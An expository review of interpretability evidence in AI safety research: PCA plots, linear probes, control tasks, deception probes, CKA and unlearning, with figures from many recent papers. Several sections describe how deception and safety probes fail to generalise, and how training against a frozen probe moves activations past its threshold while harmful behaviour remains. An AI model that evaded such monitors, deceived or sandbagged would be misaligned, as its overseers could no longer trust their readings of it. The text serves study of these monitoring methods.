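In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) found that agents were least safe at the start of a session. They created 400 harmful requests for agents with tools, in settings such as banking and email, and presented each one after between 0 and 20 ordinary tasks unrelated to safety. All seven models behaved more safely after 20 tasks than after none. The share of safe responses rose from 6 to 58 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B, and from 83 to 92 per cent in the largest Gemma 4 model they tested.

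Sun and colleagues recorded the activation at the first token of each reply and coloured each point on the plot by whether the agent then acted safely. A straight line on the two-component plot separated safe from unsafe runs with an accuracy above 0.9. When more tasks came before the same requests, their activations moved from the unsafe side of the line to the safe side. Sun and colleagues call this "mechanistic evidence" that a longer conversation moves the model into a region where safe behaviour is activated, and say it explains why the models become safer.

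A line in two dimensions can fit very few chance patterns, so its accuracy shows that the outcome can often be predicted from two components as the reply begins. Whether an accuracy of 0.9 is much better than guessing depends on how often the model acts safely. The large Gemma model acted safely in about 88 per cent of runs, averaged over all depths, so always guessing "safe" would be about as accurate. Llama 3.1 8B acted safely in just under half of its runs, so 0.9 would be far better than guessing for that model.

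The movement of the dots across the line restates the change in behaviour and cannot explain it. If a line classifies more than 90 per cent of runs correctly, the share of dots on its safe side must be within 10 percentage points of the share of runs that were safe. So when the models behave more safely and the line still fits, most of the dots have to cross it. The activations also come from the first token of the reply, when the agent may already have made its decision.

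Conversation length could also explain the separation. Llama 3.1 8B acted unsafely in almost every run without preceding tasks, so a line separating safe from unsafe runs would also partly separate long conversations from short ones. A clear separation between safe and unsafe runs with the same number of preceding tasks would be better evidence. Only an intervention that moved activations across the line could show that their position on the plot affects behaviour.

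The paper's experiments on the conversations come closer to identifying a cause. When Sun and colleagues kept the earlier task requests but replaced the agent's replies with agreeable, random or empty text, safety still improved. Starting from a history of empty messages, restoring only the requests increased safety by 17 percentage points on average, while restoring only the replies increased it by 8, so the requests mattered more. Sun and colleagues suggest that the requests gradually activate an "agent persona", but they did not test this directly in these experiments.

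The behavioural effect also held on tests the researchers had not designed. Training on twenty ordinary tasks raised safety scores by an average of 23 points on AgentHarm, a set of explicitly harmful agent tasks, and by 8 points on Agent Safety Bench, whose cases are less clear-cut. The models performed about as well as before on two tests of ordinary tool use. A developer could act on these results without accepting any claim about regions in a plot.

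### Overlap as a sign of no side effects

Researchers also use PCA to argue that something has not changed. In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) wanted to make models refuse more harmful requests without making them worse at anything else. They first created a "teacher" by adding a refusal direction to the original model's activations at every token, which made it refuse harmful and harmless requests alike. They then trained a copy of the original model to match the teacher's probabilities for only 50 tokens associated with refusal, using only 100 harmful requests as training data.

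To look for side effects, they took 300 general prompts from AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions, and plotted the last-layer activation at the final token of each. The trained model's dots overlapped the original model's almost entirely, while the teacher's lay far away. They concluded that the training had kept the safety changes separate from the model's general abilities.

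The third eigenvalue, λ₃, would help the reader judge how much the overlap means. If two equally large groups of activations have centres a distance δ apart in a direction that the plot leaves out, this alone gives that direction a variance of at least δ²/4. No omitted direction can have a variance greater than λ₃, so δ can be at most 2√λ₃. In the invented example, λ₃ is 1, which allows a hidden distance of up to 2, and harmful and harmless prompts are exactly that far apart. If a paper reported a small λ₃ alongside the overlap, readers could rule out a large hidden shift between the two models' averages, but not a small shift with a large effect.

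If the PCA was fitted to all three models together, the teacher's very large shift would have largely determined the axes. Differences between the original and the trained model would then appear only if they lay along those axes, and even those would look tiny on a scale wide enough to include the teacher.

The behavioural tests, on seven safety benchmarks and five of general ability, allow a more precise judgement than the plot. On Qwen2.5 7B, the average rate of unsafe answers fell from 4.6 to 1.5 per cent, while the average ability score rose from 68.9 to 69.2. This is good evidence that safety improved with little or no loss of general ability. On Llama 3.2 3B, unsafe answers fell from 5.3 to 4.1 per cent, and the ability score fell from 63.6 to 62.9. Llama's score on AlpacaEval, the source of the plot's prompts, fell by 2 points, although its dots overlapped the original model's almost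 perfectly.

On Llama 3 8B, training hardly changed the rate of unsafe answers, which fell from 3.75 to 3.54 per cent. The model's plot showed an equally good overlap, but activations will naturally change little when training barely changes the model. The overlap is therefore weak evidence that the method can add safety without side effects.

### What the first two components can miss

The problem in the invented example, where harmfulness came third, has occurred in a real model. Teo and colleagues plotted harmful and harmless prompts in Gemma 1.1 7B on the first two components, and the two kinds were mixed together. Yet the model refused 92 per cent of the harmful requests in their tests and none of the harmless ones. This puzzled them because they had theorised that large models represent safety along a direction. When they added a third component, a flat plane separated the two kinds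 of prompt.

They examined more components because the two-component plot contradicted what they expected. If they had expected no separation, the same plot would have seemed to confirm it. Researchers should therefore set any rule for how many components to examine before anyone sees the result.

Teo and colleagues wanted to protect models against attackers who find the refusal direction and use it to disable refusals. In one defence, they inserted a bottleneck that squeezes activations through fewer dimensions, then fine-tuned the model. In Llama 2 7B, harmful and harmless prompts separated clearly on the first two principal components before this change but were mixed afterwards. Without an attack, the modified model still refused every harmful request in the test and none of the harmless ones, so its activations must have differed between the two in a way that the plot did not show.

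In this case, the model remained safe even though the visible separation disappeared. Under the attack that the defence was designed for, the fine-tuned model refused 95 per cent of harmful requests, whereas the original refused only 3 per cent. Anyone who used separation as a measure of safety would have concluded that the fine-tuning had damaged the model. Teo and colleagues read the mixed plot as a sign of success, since a direction that an attacker cannot find is harder to exploit. They therefore treat wider separation as a weakness, although some other safety papers count it as progress.

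Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, had already studied why a feature that is important to behaviour might have so little variance. They trained a small network to report two features of lists of 32 binary inputs, so they knew which features it had to compute. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether an odd number of four other inputs were switched on. The two features were statistically independent and each had its own output, so they played equivalent roles in the task.

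The network computed both features without error in a test on new inputs. Lampinen and colleagues then used linear regression to predict the activations in the layer just before the output from each feature's value, and calculated how much of the total variance each feature explained. The easy feature explained far more than the hard one. On a plot of the first two components, the activations formed two clusters that depended entirely on the easy feature. The hard feature had almost no visible effect on the plot and appeared only in later components, although the network had learned it equally well.

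The easy feature accounted for more variance partly because the network learned it first, almost at once. Its variance kept growing long afterwards, especially while the network was improving fastest on the hard feature. Teaching the hard feature first narrowed the gap in variance but did not close it. Hard features can also be computed in more ways, which spreads their variance over several patterns. The gap disappeared when the researchers taught the hard feature first and counted all of these patterns.

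The same broad bias appeared in other kinds of network, including transformers, which language models use, though some combinations of network, training method and task weakened or reversed it. If this bias holds for safety training, language and format would have an advantage in any PCA plot, because a model can detect them easily and learns them early. Judging whether a bank transfer would hurt somebody is much harder, and safety training comes late. Nobody has shown that large models follow this pattern in safety training, but Gemma's third component makes it plausible that they sometimes do.

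### Patterns that PCA creates

A plot can also contain shapes that have no counterpart in the data. Geneticists and neuroscientists encountered this problem before AI researchers did. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies, the earliest from 2008, in which data without any oscillation produced oscillating principal components. These "phantom oscillations" can arise from noise, small misalignments between observations, or smoothness along a continuum such as time or space.

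When data vary smoothly along a continuum, neighbouring observations resemble each other and the resemblance fades with distance. This makes the principal components approximately waves. The first rises from one end of the continuum to the other, the second rises and falls, and each later one oscillates faster and accounts for less variance. A plot of the first component against the second therefore shows an arch, even if the underlying process has no turning point.

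An arch in a principal-component plot of activations recorded at successive stages of training, or at successive turns of a conversation, might suggest that a model first moved towards safety and then turned back. Before accepting that interpretation, safety researchers should check whether a steady or random drift would produce the same curve.

Kitouni and colleagues trained networks to predict properties of atomic nuclei and found that PCA arranged the numbers of protons and neutrons in a spiral. They argued that the spiral was meaningful, partly because it differed from the patterns noise would produce, and partly because of a test on the network. They kept only the first k principal components of a layer's activations, set the rest to zero, converted the result back to ordinary activations and let the network finish its calculation. With a fairly small k, the network predicted the binding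 energy of nuclei almost as well as before.

Restricting a model to the two plotted components is also a useful test of a safety plot. If the model still refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, those components contain enough information for the behaviour. If it fails, the plot has left out something the model needs. Lampinen and colleagues' network should fail on the hard feature, since its first two components carry almost no information about that feature.

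### Simplifications that fail on new inputs

Even a simplification that passes this test may mislead outside the data used to make it. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, using small transformers trained on strings of brackets. The strings had 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep, and the network had to predict which type should close next. This requires finding the most recent bracket that is still open, which may be many positions back.

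To attend to earlier tokens, a transformer computes a query vector for the current token and a key vector for each earlier one, then takes most information from the tokens whose keys best match the query. Friedman and colleagues simplified these vectors with singular value decomposition, a close relative of PCA. They computed the main directions from 1,000 training strings, projected every key and query in the second layer onto the first few, and ran the network with the simplified vectors instead.

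A simplified network that kept only four of the original's 32 dimensions nearly always made the same prediction as the original on new strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training. On strings with unfamiliar patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified version often disagreed with it. Someone who studied only the four dimensions would have understood the network's behaviour on familiar patterns but wrongly predicted that it would fail on unfamiliar ones.

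A simplification can also make the original network look more capable than it is. A different simplified version, which the researchers forced to attend only to the single best-matching token, did slightly better than the original on strings nested more deeply than any in training. The researchers found similar mismatches in larger models trained to complete Java code and then tested on other programming languages. The gaps were widest for predictions that depended on using one particular feature exactly, and smaller where many local clues pointed to the same answer.

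Bracket matching is very different from refusing a harmful request, but the same failure can occur on other tasks because PCA ranks directions by their variance on the inputs the researcher supplied. A direction that varies little on those inputs may vary a lot on others, and the network may depend on it there.

In the running example, the developer plots the model's activations on English chat prompts before and after refusal training. None of the prompts contains a tool description, so a direction that responds only to tool descriptions has no variance and PCA ranks it last, however strongly it pushes the agent towards acting. The developer could make this direction vary by adding agent prompts, but those also differ from chat prompts in length and format, and these differences could easily dominate the first two components.

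## What a linear probe shows

A linear probe learns from labelled examples, so it can find a small but consistent difference between harmful and harmless prompts that a PCA plot would miss. For the same reason, it can find a direction that fits meaningless labels, so researchers need to run several checks before treating a high score as evidence.

### The formula and the loss

Many safety probes are logistic regressions. For an activation x, the probe computes a score

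s = w·x + b,

where w is a list of weights, one for each number in x, and b is an offset. It then converts the score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). A score of 0 gives a probability of one half, which is the usual threshold for calling a prompt harmful. The prompts that score exactly 0 lie on a flat boundary at right angles to w. Moving an activation along that boundary leaves its score unchanged, so the probe is blind to everything except movement along w.

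Training chooses w and b to minimise the loss

L = −(1/n) Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + λ‖w‖²,

where yᵢ is 1 if prompt i is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. The last term penalises large weights, and λ sets how heavily. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, x = (2, −1), and the probe has w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1. The score is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and p is about 0.82. If the prompt is harmful, it adds only 0.20 to the sum. If it is harmless, it adds 1.70, and training will shift the weights to lower its score.

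A property is decodable from a set of activations if a probe can use them to predict the property on examples the probe was not fitted to. A property can be decodable even if the model never uses it. This could be true of a prompt's length, its harmfulness, or whether the model is about to answer correctly.

Whether a probe can decode a property also depends on how flexible the probe is. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out that if the activations preserve all the information in the input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them. Such a probe might learn to identify harmful requests from activations that record only their words. Restricting the probe to a weighted sum reduces this risk but does not remove it.

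### Why perfect separation is cheap

A theorem about counting explains why accuracy on the training prompts means so little. Take n activations with d numbers each, and label each one harmful or harmless in any way at all. There are 2ⁿ possible labellings. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, gives the number of them that a flat boundary through the origin can separate perfectly:

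C(n, d) = 2 × [(n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose d−1)].

The formula requires the activations to be in general position, meaning that every set of d or fewer of them is linearly independent. Allowing an offset b has the same effect as adding one dimension.

*Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) gives a short proof that adds one point at a time. A separable labelling of the first n points extends to the new point in two ways if one of its separating boundaries can pass exactly through that point, because a tiny tilt then puts the point on either side. Otherwise it extends in only one way. Forcing the boundary through a given point removes one degree of freedom, so C(n, d−1) labellings extend in two ways. Therefore C(n+1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d−1), and repeating this step gives the formula.

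For four points on a sheet of paper and a line that may lie anywhere, d is 3, and the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings. If the points are the corners of a square, the two exceptions are the labellings that give one pair of opposite corners one label and the other pair the other label.

For 600 prompts with activations of 4,096 numbers each, the sum includes every non-zero term, so it equals 2⁵⁹⁹ and C is 2⁶⁰⁰, the number of possible labellings. A researcher could label each prompt by tossing a coin and still find a boundary that separates the two labels without error. The share of separable labellings falls to one half only at 8,192 prompts, twice the number of dimensions. Cover proposed this number as the natural capacity of such a classifier. Real activations may not be in perfectly general position, and a large λ can keep training from reaching a perfect fit, but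 neither makes a perfect fit to 600 prompts impressive.

Only accuracy on held-out prompts, those not used in training, can show that the probe has found a real pattern. The 600 labelled prompts do not by themselves determine the label of a new one. If the new activation is also in general position, one perfect boundary puts it on the harmful side and another puts it on the harmless side. Cover deliberately left out two things that help in practice: members of a category tend to bunch together, and training methods tend to place the boundary midway between the groups. High held-out accuracy therefore shows that the harmful prompts have something in common that the harmless ones lack, but that common factor may not be harm.

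### Control tasks and selectivity

Held-out accuracy can mislead when the same words or topics occur in both the training and test sets. Hewitt and Liang devised control tasks to measure how much a probe could achieve by memorising words. They studied probes that read a word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and used that tag wherever the word occurred. A probe can predict these tags only by recognising individual words and memorising their tags. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

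A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on real parts of speech and 71.2 per cent on the random tags, so its selectivity was 26.0 points. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real task, but the network could have done nearly as well by memorising words. Accuracy and selectivity also ranked ELMo's layers differently. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4 points).

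In a hypothetical safety example, a developer has 1,000 requests, 20 on each of 50 topics such as locks, medicines and tax. Every topic occurs in both the training and the test set. For the control, the developer tosses a coin for each topic and gives all 20 requests on that topic the same random label.

| Probe | Accuracy on harm | Accuracy on control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible | 95% | 88% | 7 points |
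| Linear | 93% | 58% | 35 points |

The linear probe is slightly less accurate but gives better evidence that something other than memorised topics separates the requests. The control works only if the coin is tossed once per topic. With a separate toss for each request, nothing learned in training would carry over to the test, so every probe would score about 50 per cent and the control could not detect memorisation. When selectivity is low, the researcher cannot tell whether the probe has exploited spurious features, as Barez and colleagues put it, so a low score does not prove that the probe has memorised topics.

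*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for controls but criticises this way of building them. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control it always has the same tag. The ideal solution to the control is therefore pure memorisation, which makes the control unlike the task it is meant to calibrate.

A control task measures a probe's capacity to memorise many arbitrary associations, but a probe can also go wrong by using one simple cue. Control tasks miss this problem, which is more serious for safety research. If most harmful prompts in a dataset begin with "How to make", a linear probe that reads only this phrase will have high selectivity, because it will score well on harm and badly on random topic labels.

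Researchers can check whether a probe relies on a suspected cue by shuffling labels among examples that share that cue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of reasoning would recover the right answer. Patching in states from early in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could have done well by detecting position alone. One control shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which kept each position's success rate but broke any other link between states and labels. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. A safety researcher could likewise shuffle harm labels among prompts with the same opening phrase, length or topic.

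### What the words alone can predict

Another check is to train a classifier on the same labels using only the words of the prompt. If it does as well as the probe, the probe provides no evidence that the model represents anything beyond the prompt's vocabulary.

*False Sense of Security* compared probes on the last layer's activations with a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases. The probes distinguished malicious from benign prompts with more than 98 per cent accuracy when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts. The naive Bayes classifier scored between 84 and 100 per cent, and mostly above 95.

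The researchers then trained each probe on one pair of datasets and tested it on others. The benign training prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and the malicious ones from either BeaverTails or ForbiddenQuestions. The test sets were Dolly, also benign, and HarmBench and AdvBench, which contain harmful requests. According to the paper, accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points, although some probes lost only about 4 points on Dolly. In Llama 3.1 70B, the probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions scored 99.4 per cent in distribution, 94.6 on Dolly, 0.5 on HarmBench and 0.4 on AdvBench.

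Because each test set contained only one class, accuracy near zero does not show that the probe was worse than guessing. A probe that labels nearly everything benign will do well on Dolly and fail almost completely on the other two. The harmful requests might still have scored higher than the benign ones, just not high enough to cross the threshold. An AUC would have shown whether they did, because it compares scores across both classes, unlike accuracy on one class at a time.

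The cleaned prompts, which might ask how to make bread instead of a bomb, are better evidence that the probes relied on the wrong cues. The probes classified only 8 to 37 per cent of these harmless prompts correctly. When the researchers also paraphrased the cleaned prompts so that they no longer resembled the malicious ones in form, accuracy rose to between 83 and 100 per cent on the two datasets they tried. Both versions were harmless, so the probes were responding mainly to phrasing.

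Some probes do outperform classifiers that see only the text. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words. For example, one prompt asks how to kill a Python process and another asks how to kill a person. On types of prompt they had not seen, the probes reached AUCs of 0.878 to 0.931 in four base models, while the best text-only classifier reached 0.728, so the probes were clearly picking up more than vocabulary.

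The probes' lead over the text classifier shrank on prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark that other researchers had built differently. There the probes scored 0.669 to 0.840 and the text classifier scored 0.640. At the default threshold, the probes also flagged 29 to 42 per cent of benign prompts that sound harmful, but at most 3 per cent of ordinary instructions. How much a probe detects beyond surface wording therefore depends on the test set, and a comparison on a single dataset can overstate it.

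### The probe and the intervention

A probe generalises to new inputs if its score still separates the two classes on those inputs. Papers on safety often conflate this property of a classifier that the researcher built with the claim that safety training generalises, which is about the behaviour of the model that the developer trained.

Either claim can be true without the other. In the experiments by Rodríguez and colleagues, the harm direction carried over to tool use but the refusals did not. *False Sense of Security* reports something close to the opposite. The probes failed on the AdvBench and HarmBench datasets, but three of the models classified 96.5 to 99.8 per cent of those requests correctly when asked whether they were safe. The probes' failure therefore did not mean that these models could not recognise harm, although recognising harm when asked is not the same as refusing.

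In the running example, suppose a probe for harmfulness works on both chat and agent prompts after refusal training. It might have worked just as well on both before the training, so the developer has to compare the model with and without the training to learn anything about its effect. The probe's success after training is not enough to show that the training produced a representation of harm that generalises.

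### Frozen and retrained probes

There are two ways to make that comparison. A frozen probe is one that the researcher trains on the original model and then applies, with the same weights and offset, to the model after the intervention. A retrained probe starts afresh on the new model's activations. Both should use the same layer and the same prompts, with a separate set of prompts for testing. If a probe worked on the original model, the possible outcomes are these:

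| Frozen probe | Retrained probe | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The property is still decodable along much the same direction as before |
| Fails | Works | The property is still decodable, but its direction or the threshold has moved |
| Fails | Fails | The property is no longer linearly decodable at this layer, though it may be elsewhere or in another form |
| Works | Fails | The retraining probably went wrong, since it could have found the frozen probe's boundary |

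The best evidence that an intervention created a representation would be that no probe could decode the property before the intervention, but a retrained probe could afterwards. This seldom happens for harmfulness, because models can already separate harmful from harmless prompts before safety training.

Tsatsos tested frozen probes on two successors of each base model: the developer's instruction-tuned chat model, and a distilled model that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its stronger reasoning model, R1. The frozen probes' AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and by −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench. On XSTest, probes trained afresh on the successors had an AUC only 0.003 to 0.052 higher than the base models' own probes. Most of what a probe could detect in the chat models was therefore already detectable before instruction tuning.

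Yet the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. Directions 35 degrees apart are still very similar in a space of 4,096 dimensions, where two random directions are nearly always within a few degrees of a right angle. The effect on a probe can also be small. Suppose each class forms a round cloud of the same size, with the centres d′ standard deviations apart. The AUC is then Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A probe at an angle θ to the best direction keeps a share cos θ of the separation, which is 87 per cent at 30 degrees. If the best possible AUC were 0.93, a probe 30 degrees off would still reach about 0.90.

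The frozen probes lost even less than this calculation predicts. On the distilled models they kept 88 to 98 per cent of the separation, compared with the 82 to 86 per cent predicted from the angles. Part of the rotation was probably in directions that don't affect the probes' scores.

Tsatsos also measured 38 directions based on labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". Under distillation, these rotated about as much as the harm direction. The harm direction's rotation alone therefore doesn't show that training reshaped the model's representation of harm in particular.

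A frozen probe can also keep working after safe behaviour has disappeared. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, studied six models that had almost entirely stopped refusing harmful requests after further fine-tuning. They trained probes on the original models and applied them unchanged to the damaged ones. The probes' AUC ranged from 0.750 to 0.995 and was higher than a word-count classifier's in 67 of 72 tests. The same prompts were also separable in base models that had never had safety training, with an AUC of 0.907 to 0.944, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 in their safety-trained versions. The researchers conclude that the surviving separation comes from the models' original training on general text. It cannot be evidence that refusal training has lasted, because it was nearly as good before that training and remained after the training's effect had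 gone.

The same experiment shows why a study should report more than the AUC. With the original threshold, the frozen probes' accuracy was at most 60 per cent in 49 of the 72 tests. Fine-tuning had shifted the scores of all prompts together, so harmful prompts still ranked above harmless ones but both often fell on the same side of the threshold. AUC depends only on the ranking, so such a shift does not change it.

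A threshold set on one dataset can also fail on another. Tsatsos set one that caught 90 per cent of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, but it caught only 19 to 34 per cent of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. A developer who plans to use a probe as an alarm needs to check both the ranking and the threshold on the new inputs.

### Deception is not one thing

Probes for deception face an additional problem, because the researcher must define deception before training the probe. A common method gives a model the same factual statement under two instructions, one to pretend to be honest and one to pretend to be deceptive. The probe learns to predict from the activations which instruction the model received. Researchers hope that the resulting direction reflects an intention to deceive and will also appear when the model lies without being told to.

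*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, the facts, the layer and the tokens. The choice of instructions explained 70.6 per cent of the variation in AUC, the layer 2.7 per cent and the facts 2.5 per cent. In Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions explained 71.0 per cent. The direction a researcher calls "deception" therefore depends heavily on how the researcher worded the contrasting instructions.

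With the standard wording, the probe's AUC ranged from 0.374 to 0.984 across ten deception datasets, with a mean of 0.689. The lowest score is worse than guessing, so on that dataset the probe tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies. In one case, the model played a company spokesperson under pressure to protect the firm's reputation. The probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive, perhaps because the truth went against the role.

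The information was present, since probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Instructions tailored to particular kinds of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure, also helped. Picking the best of these for each dataset after seeing the results raised the mean to 0.797, but the best single probe chosen in advance scored only 0.721. Someone who had tested on only one dataset might have mistaken a near-perfect score for evidence of a general lie detector.

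Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, investigated why such probes transfer badly. They trained a probe on role-played deception in Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on three other datasets. Its AUC was 0.874 and 0.706 on the two about insider trading and 0.606 on the one about sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test). Probes trained on each new dataset, using only the first 100 principal components of the original activations, reached 0.869 to 0.950. The activations therefore differed between deceptive and honest answers, but the original probe had learned a direction that worked mainly for role play.

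They next searched for a small set of components that would let a probe trained only on role play transfer to the new datasets. With 8 to 15 components, the probe came close to those trained on the new data. The search used labels from the new datasets, so it shows what is possible, not what a developer could expect on unfamiliar inputs. Choosing the same number of components by variance worked far less well on the two harder datasets. They also had a language model choose components from descriptions of the examples that activated them, without seeing the new data. This raised the AUC from 0.706 to 0.881 on the harder insider-trading set but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging.

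Some probes transfer well. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on synthetic conversations to recognise exchanges that could lead to serious harm. The probes' mean AUC on varied real-world data was above 0.91, according to a workshop abstract of that work. Whether a conversation is high-stakes depends largely on what the text is about, so it may be easier to read from activations than whether the model intends to lie. *Probing the Misaligned Thinking Process of Language Models* has narrower targets, dividing misaligned behaviour into 18 indicators and looking for each with linear probes.

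### Reading the situation instead of the action

Ideally, a safety monitor would warn before a model does something harmful. *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* (Fomin, David and LeVi) tests whether internal readouts can give that warning or only reflect the prompt and the conversation so far.

A direction found in a Qwen coding model separated a fine-tuned version from the original with an AUC of 1.000. However, the reading along this direction did not cross its threshold in any of the 342 cases examined in which the model continued an unsafe course of action that had already begun. A probe can therefore detect that fine-tuning has changed a model's internals without giving any warning that the model will behave unsafely.

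In Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on the last token of a partly written unsafe answer could identify the prompt's subject area almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.999. The best probe for the model's future behaviour reached an AUC of 0.801, but its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points higher than always guessing the more common outcome. Probes trained in one subject area and tested in another gave no improvement in five of six combinations. If unsafe continuations are more common in some areas than in others, a probe can partly predict behaviour by recognising the area, and this advantage will disappear when the area changes.

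Developers can guard against this by comparing runs in which the situation is the same but the model acts differently. In the running example, the developer would collect runs on the same kind of bank transfer, some ending in refusal and others in payment, and test whether the probe can tell them apart before the model acts. A probe that only detects bank transfers would score about 0.5.

### When the probe becomes the target

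Even a well-tested deception probe usually detects a conflict between what a model treats as true or good and what it does. Haralambiev (2026) argues in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* that a model can behave badly without any such conflict, so a low reading does not show that the model will behave well.

A probe's score also becomes weaker evidence once developers train a model to lower it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compared training against a frozen probe with training against probes refitted as the model changed. With the frozen probe, training moved the activations to the safe side of the boundary and would have looked successful from the score alone, but much of the unwanted behaviour remained. With the refitted probes, models became less harmful and more honest on separate tests of behaviour.

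Freshly trained probes could still decode harmfulness and dishonesty after the successful training, with AUCs similar to those before it. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, likewise found that retraining probes after fine-tuning restored high detection accuracy. A new probe can therefore detect the property again, but its AUC does not show whether the model behaves better. The AUC measures how well the probe separates safe from unsafe examples, and it can be equally high whether the model produces unsafe answers rarely or often.

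## When representations and behaviour come apart

A probe tests for one named property, so researchers who don't know in advance what training has altered often use a score for how much a model's activations have changed overall. This score doesn't reliably show whether the trained behaviour will last and generalise or is only superficial. In experiments, both large and small changes have accompanied behaviour that held and behaviour that failed.

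Much of the evidence comes from unlearning, which is useful here because researchers know exactly what the model should have lost. For small models, they can also train a comparison model that never learned it.

### Measuring similarity with CKA

Several of these studies use centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two sets of activations on the same inputs. A researcher runs n inputs through two models, such as a model before and after training, and records one activation per input at a chosen layer. The activations from one model form the rows of a matrix X, and those from the other form the rows of Y. After subtracting the average of each column, the researcher computes

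CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of A. The score runs from 0 to 1. Roughly, it measures whether pairs of inputs that are similar in one model are also similar in the other. Rotating all the activations, or multiplying them all by the same number, leaves it unchanged. This is useful because two models can lay out the same information along different axes.

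The score also misses some things, as a calculation with the invented example from the discussion of PCA shows. In that example, the model's activations varied along three axes: length (variance 9), language (variance 4) and harmfulness (variance 1).

| Change to the model | CKA with the original |
|---|---|
| Every activation shifts by the same amount | 1 |
| The harmfulness axis disappears | 0.995 |
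| The distance between harmful and harmless prompts triples | 0.80 |

CKA subtracts the averages, which removes any shift that all inputs share. Each axis then counts in proportion to the square of its variance, so harmfulness contributes only 1/98 of the original model's total. A model that had entirely lost the distinction between harmful and harmless prompts at this layer would still have a CKA of 0.995. Widening the gap between groups that were already perfectly separated would lower the score much further. Neither a high nor a low CKA is therefore enough to show whether anything important has changed.

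### Little change, and forgetting that did not last

Unlearning is supposed to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain data, the forget set, without harming its performance on other data, the retain set. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, investigated whether it removes knowledge or only suppresses it. Their main test was relearning. They fine-tuned the unlearned model briefly, on no more data than the model had been asked to forget, and checked whether its performance returned. This gave them four regimes:

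| | Relearning restores accuracy on the forget set | Relearning does not restore it |
|---|---|---|
| **Only the forget set suffers** | Reversible, non-catastrophic | Irreversible, non-catastrophic (the goal) |
| **The retain set suffers too** | Reversible, catastrophic | Irreversible, catastrophic |

One experiment tested six methods for making the language model Yi-6B forget a set of scientific abstracts and computer code. One method combined gradient ascent, which increases the model's error on the forget set, with a penalty for changing its predictions on the retain set. A single round lowered accuracy on the forget set from 78.9 per cent to between 66 and 71 per cent, depending on the learning rate. Fine-tuning once on the forget set restored accuracy to about 77 per cent. With gradient ascent alone, the CKA similarity between the original and unlearned models' representations stayed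 close to 1 in every layer.

Here the small internal change was reasonable evidence that the forgetting was superficial. Xu and colleagues explain that a model's output probabilities are very sensitive to small changes in its weights, especially in the final layers. Accuracy can therefore drop sharply even when the earlier layers compute nearly the same thing as before.

They then made 100 successive requests to forget different data. To summarise the internal change, they used the mean PCA distance. At each layer, they projected the average activation onto the original model's first two principal components, measured how far it had moved from its original position, and averaged these distances over the layers. For gradient ascent alone, averaged over four runs, the results on the forget set were:

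| Learning rate | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after relearning | Distance after unlearning | Distance after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 80.8% | 9.6 | 2.1 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 80.0% | 11.5 | 1.4 |
| 0.00003 | 0.05% | 2.1% | 133 | 105 |

After unlearning, the three models' accuracy on the retain set fell from 65.5 per cent to 14.4, 6.2 and 0 per cent. At the two lower learning rates, relearning from the forget set alone restored it to about 65 per cent. This is hard to explain unless most of the underlying ability had survived unlearning.

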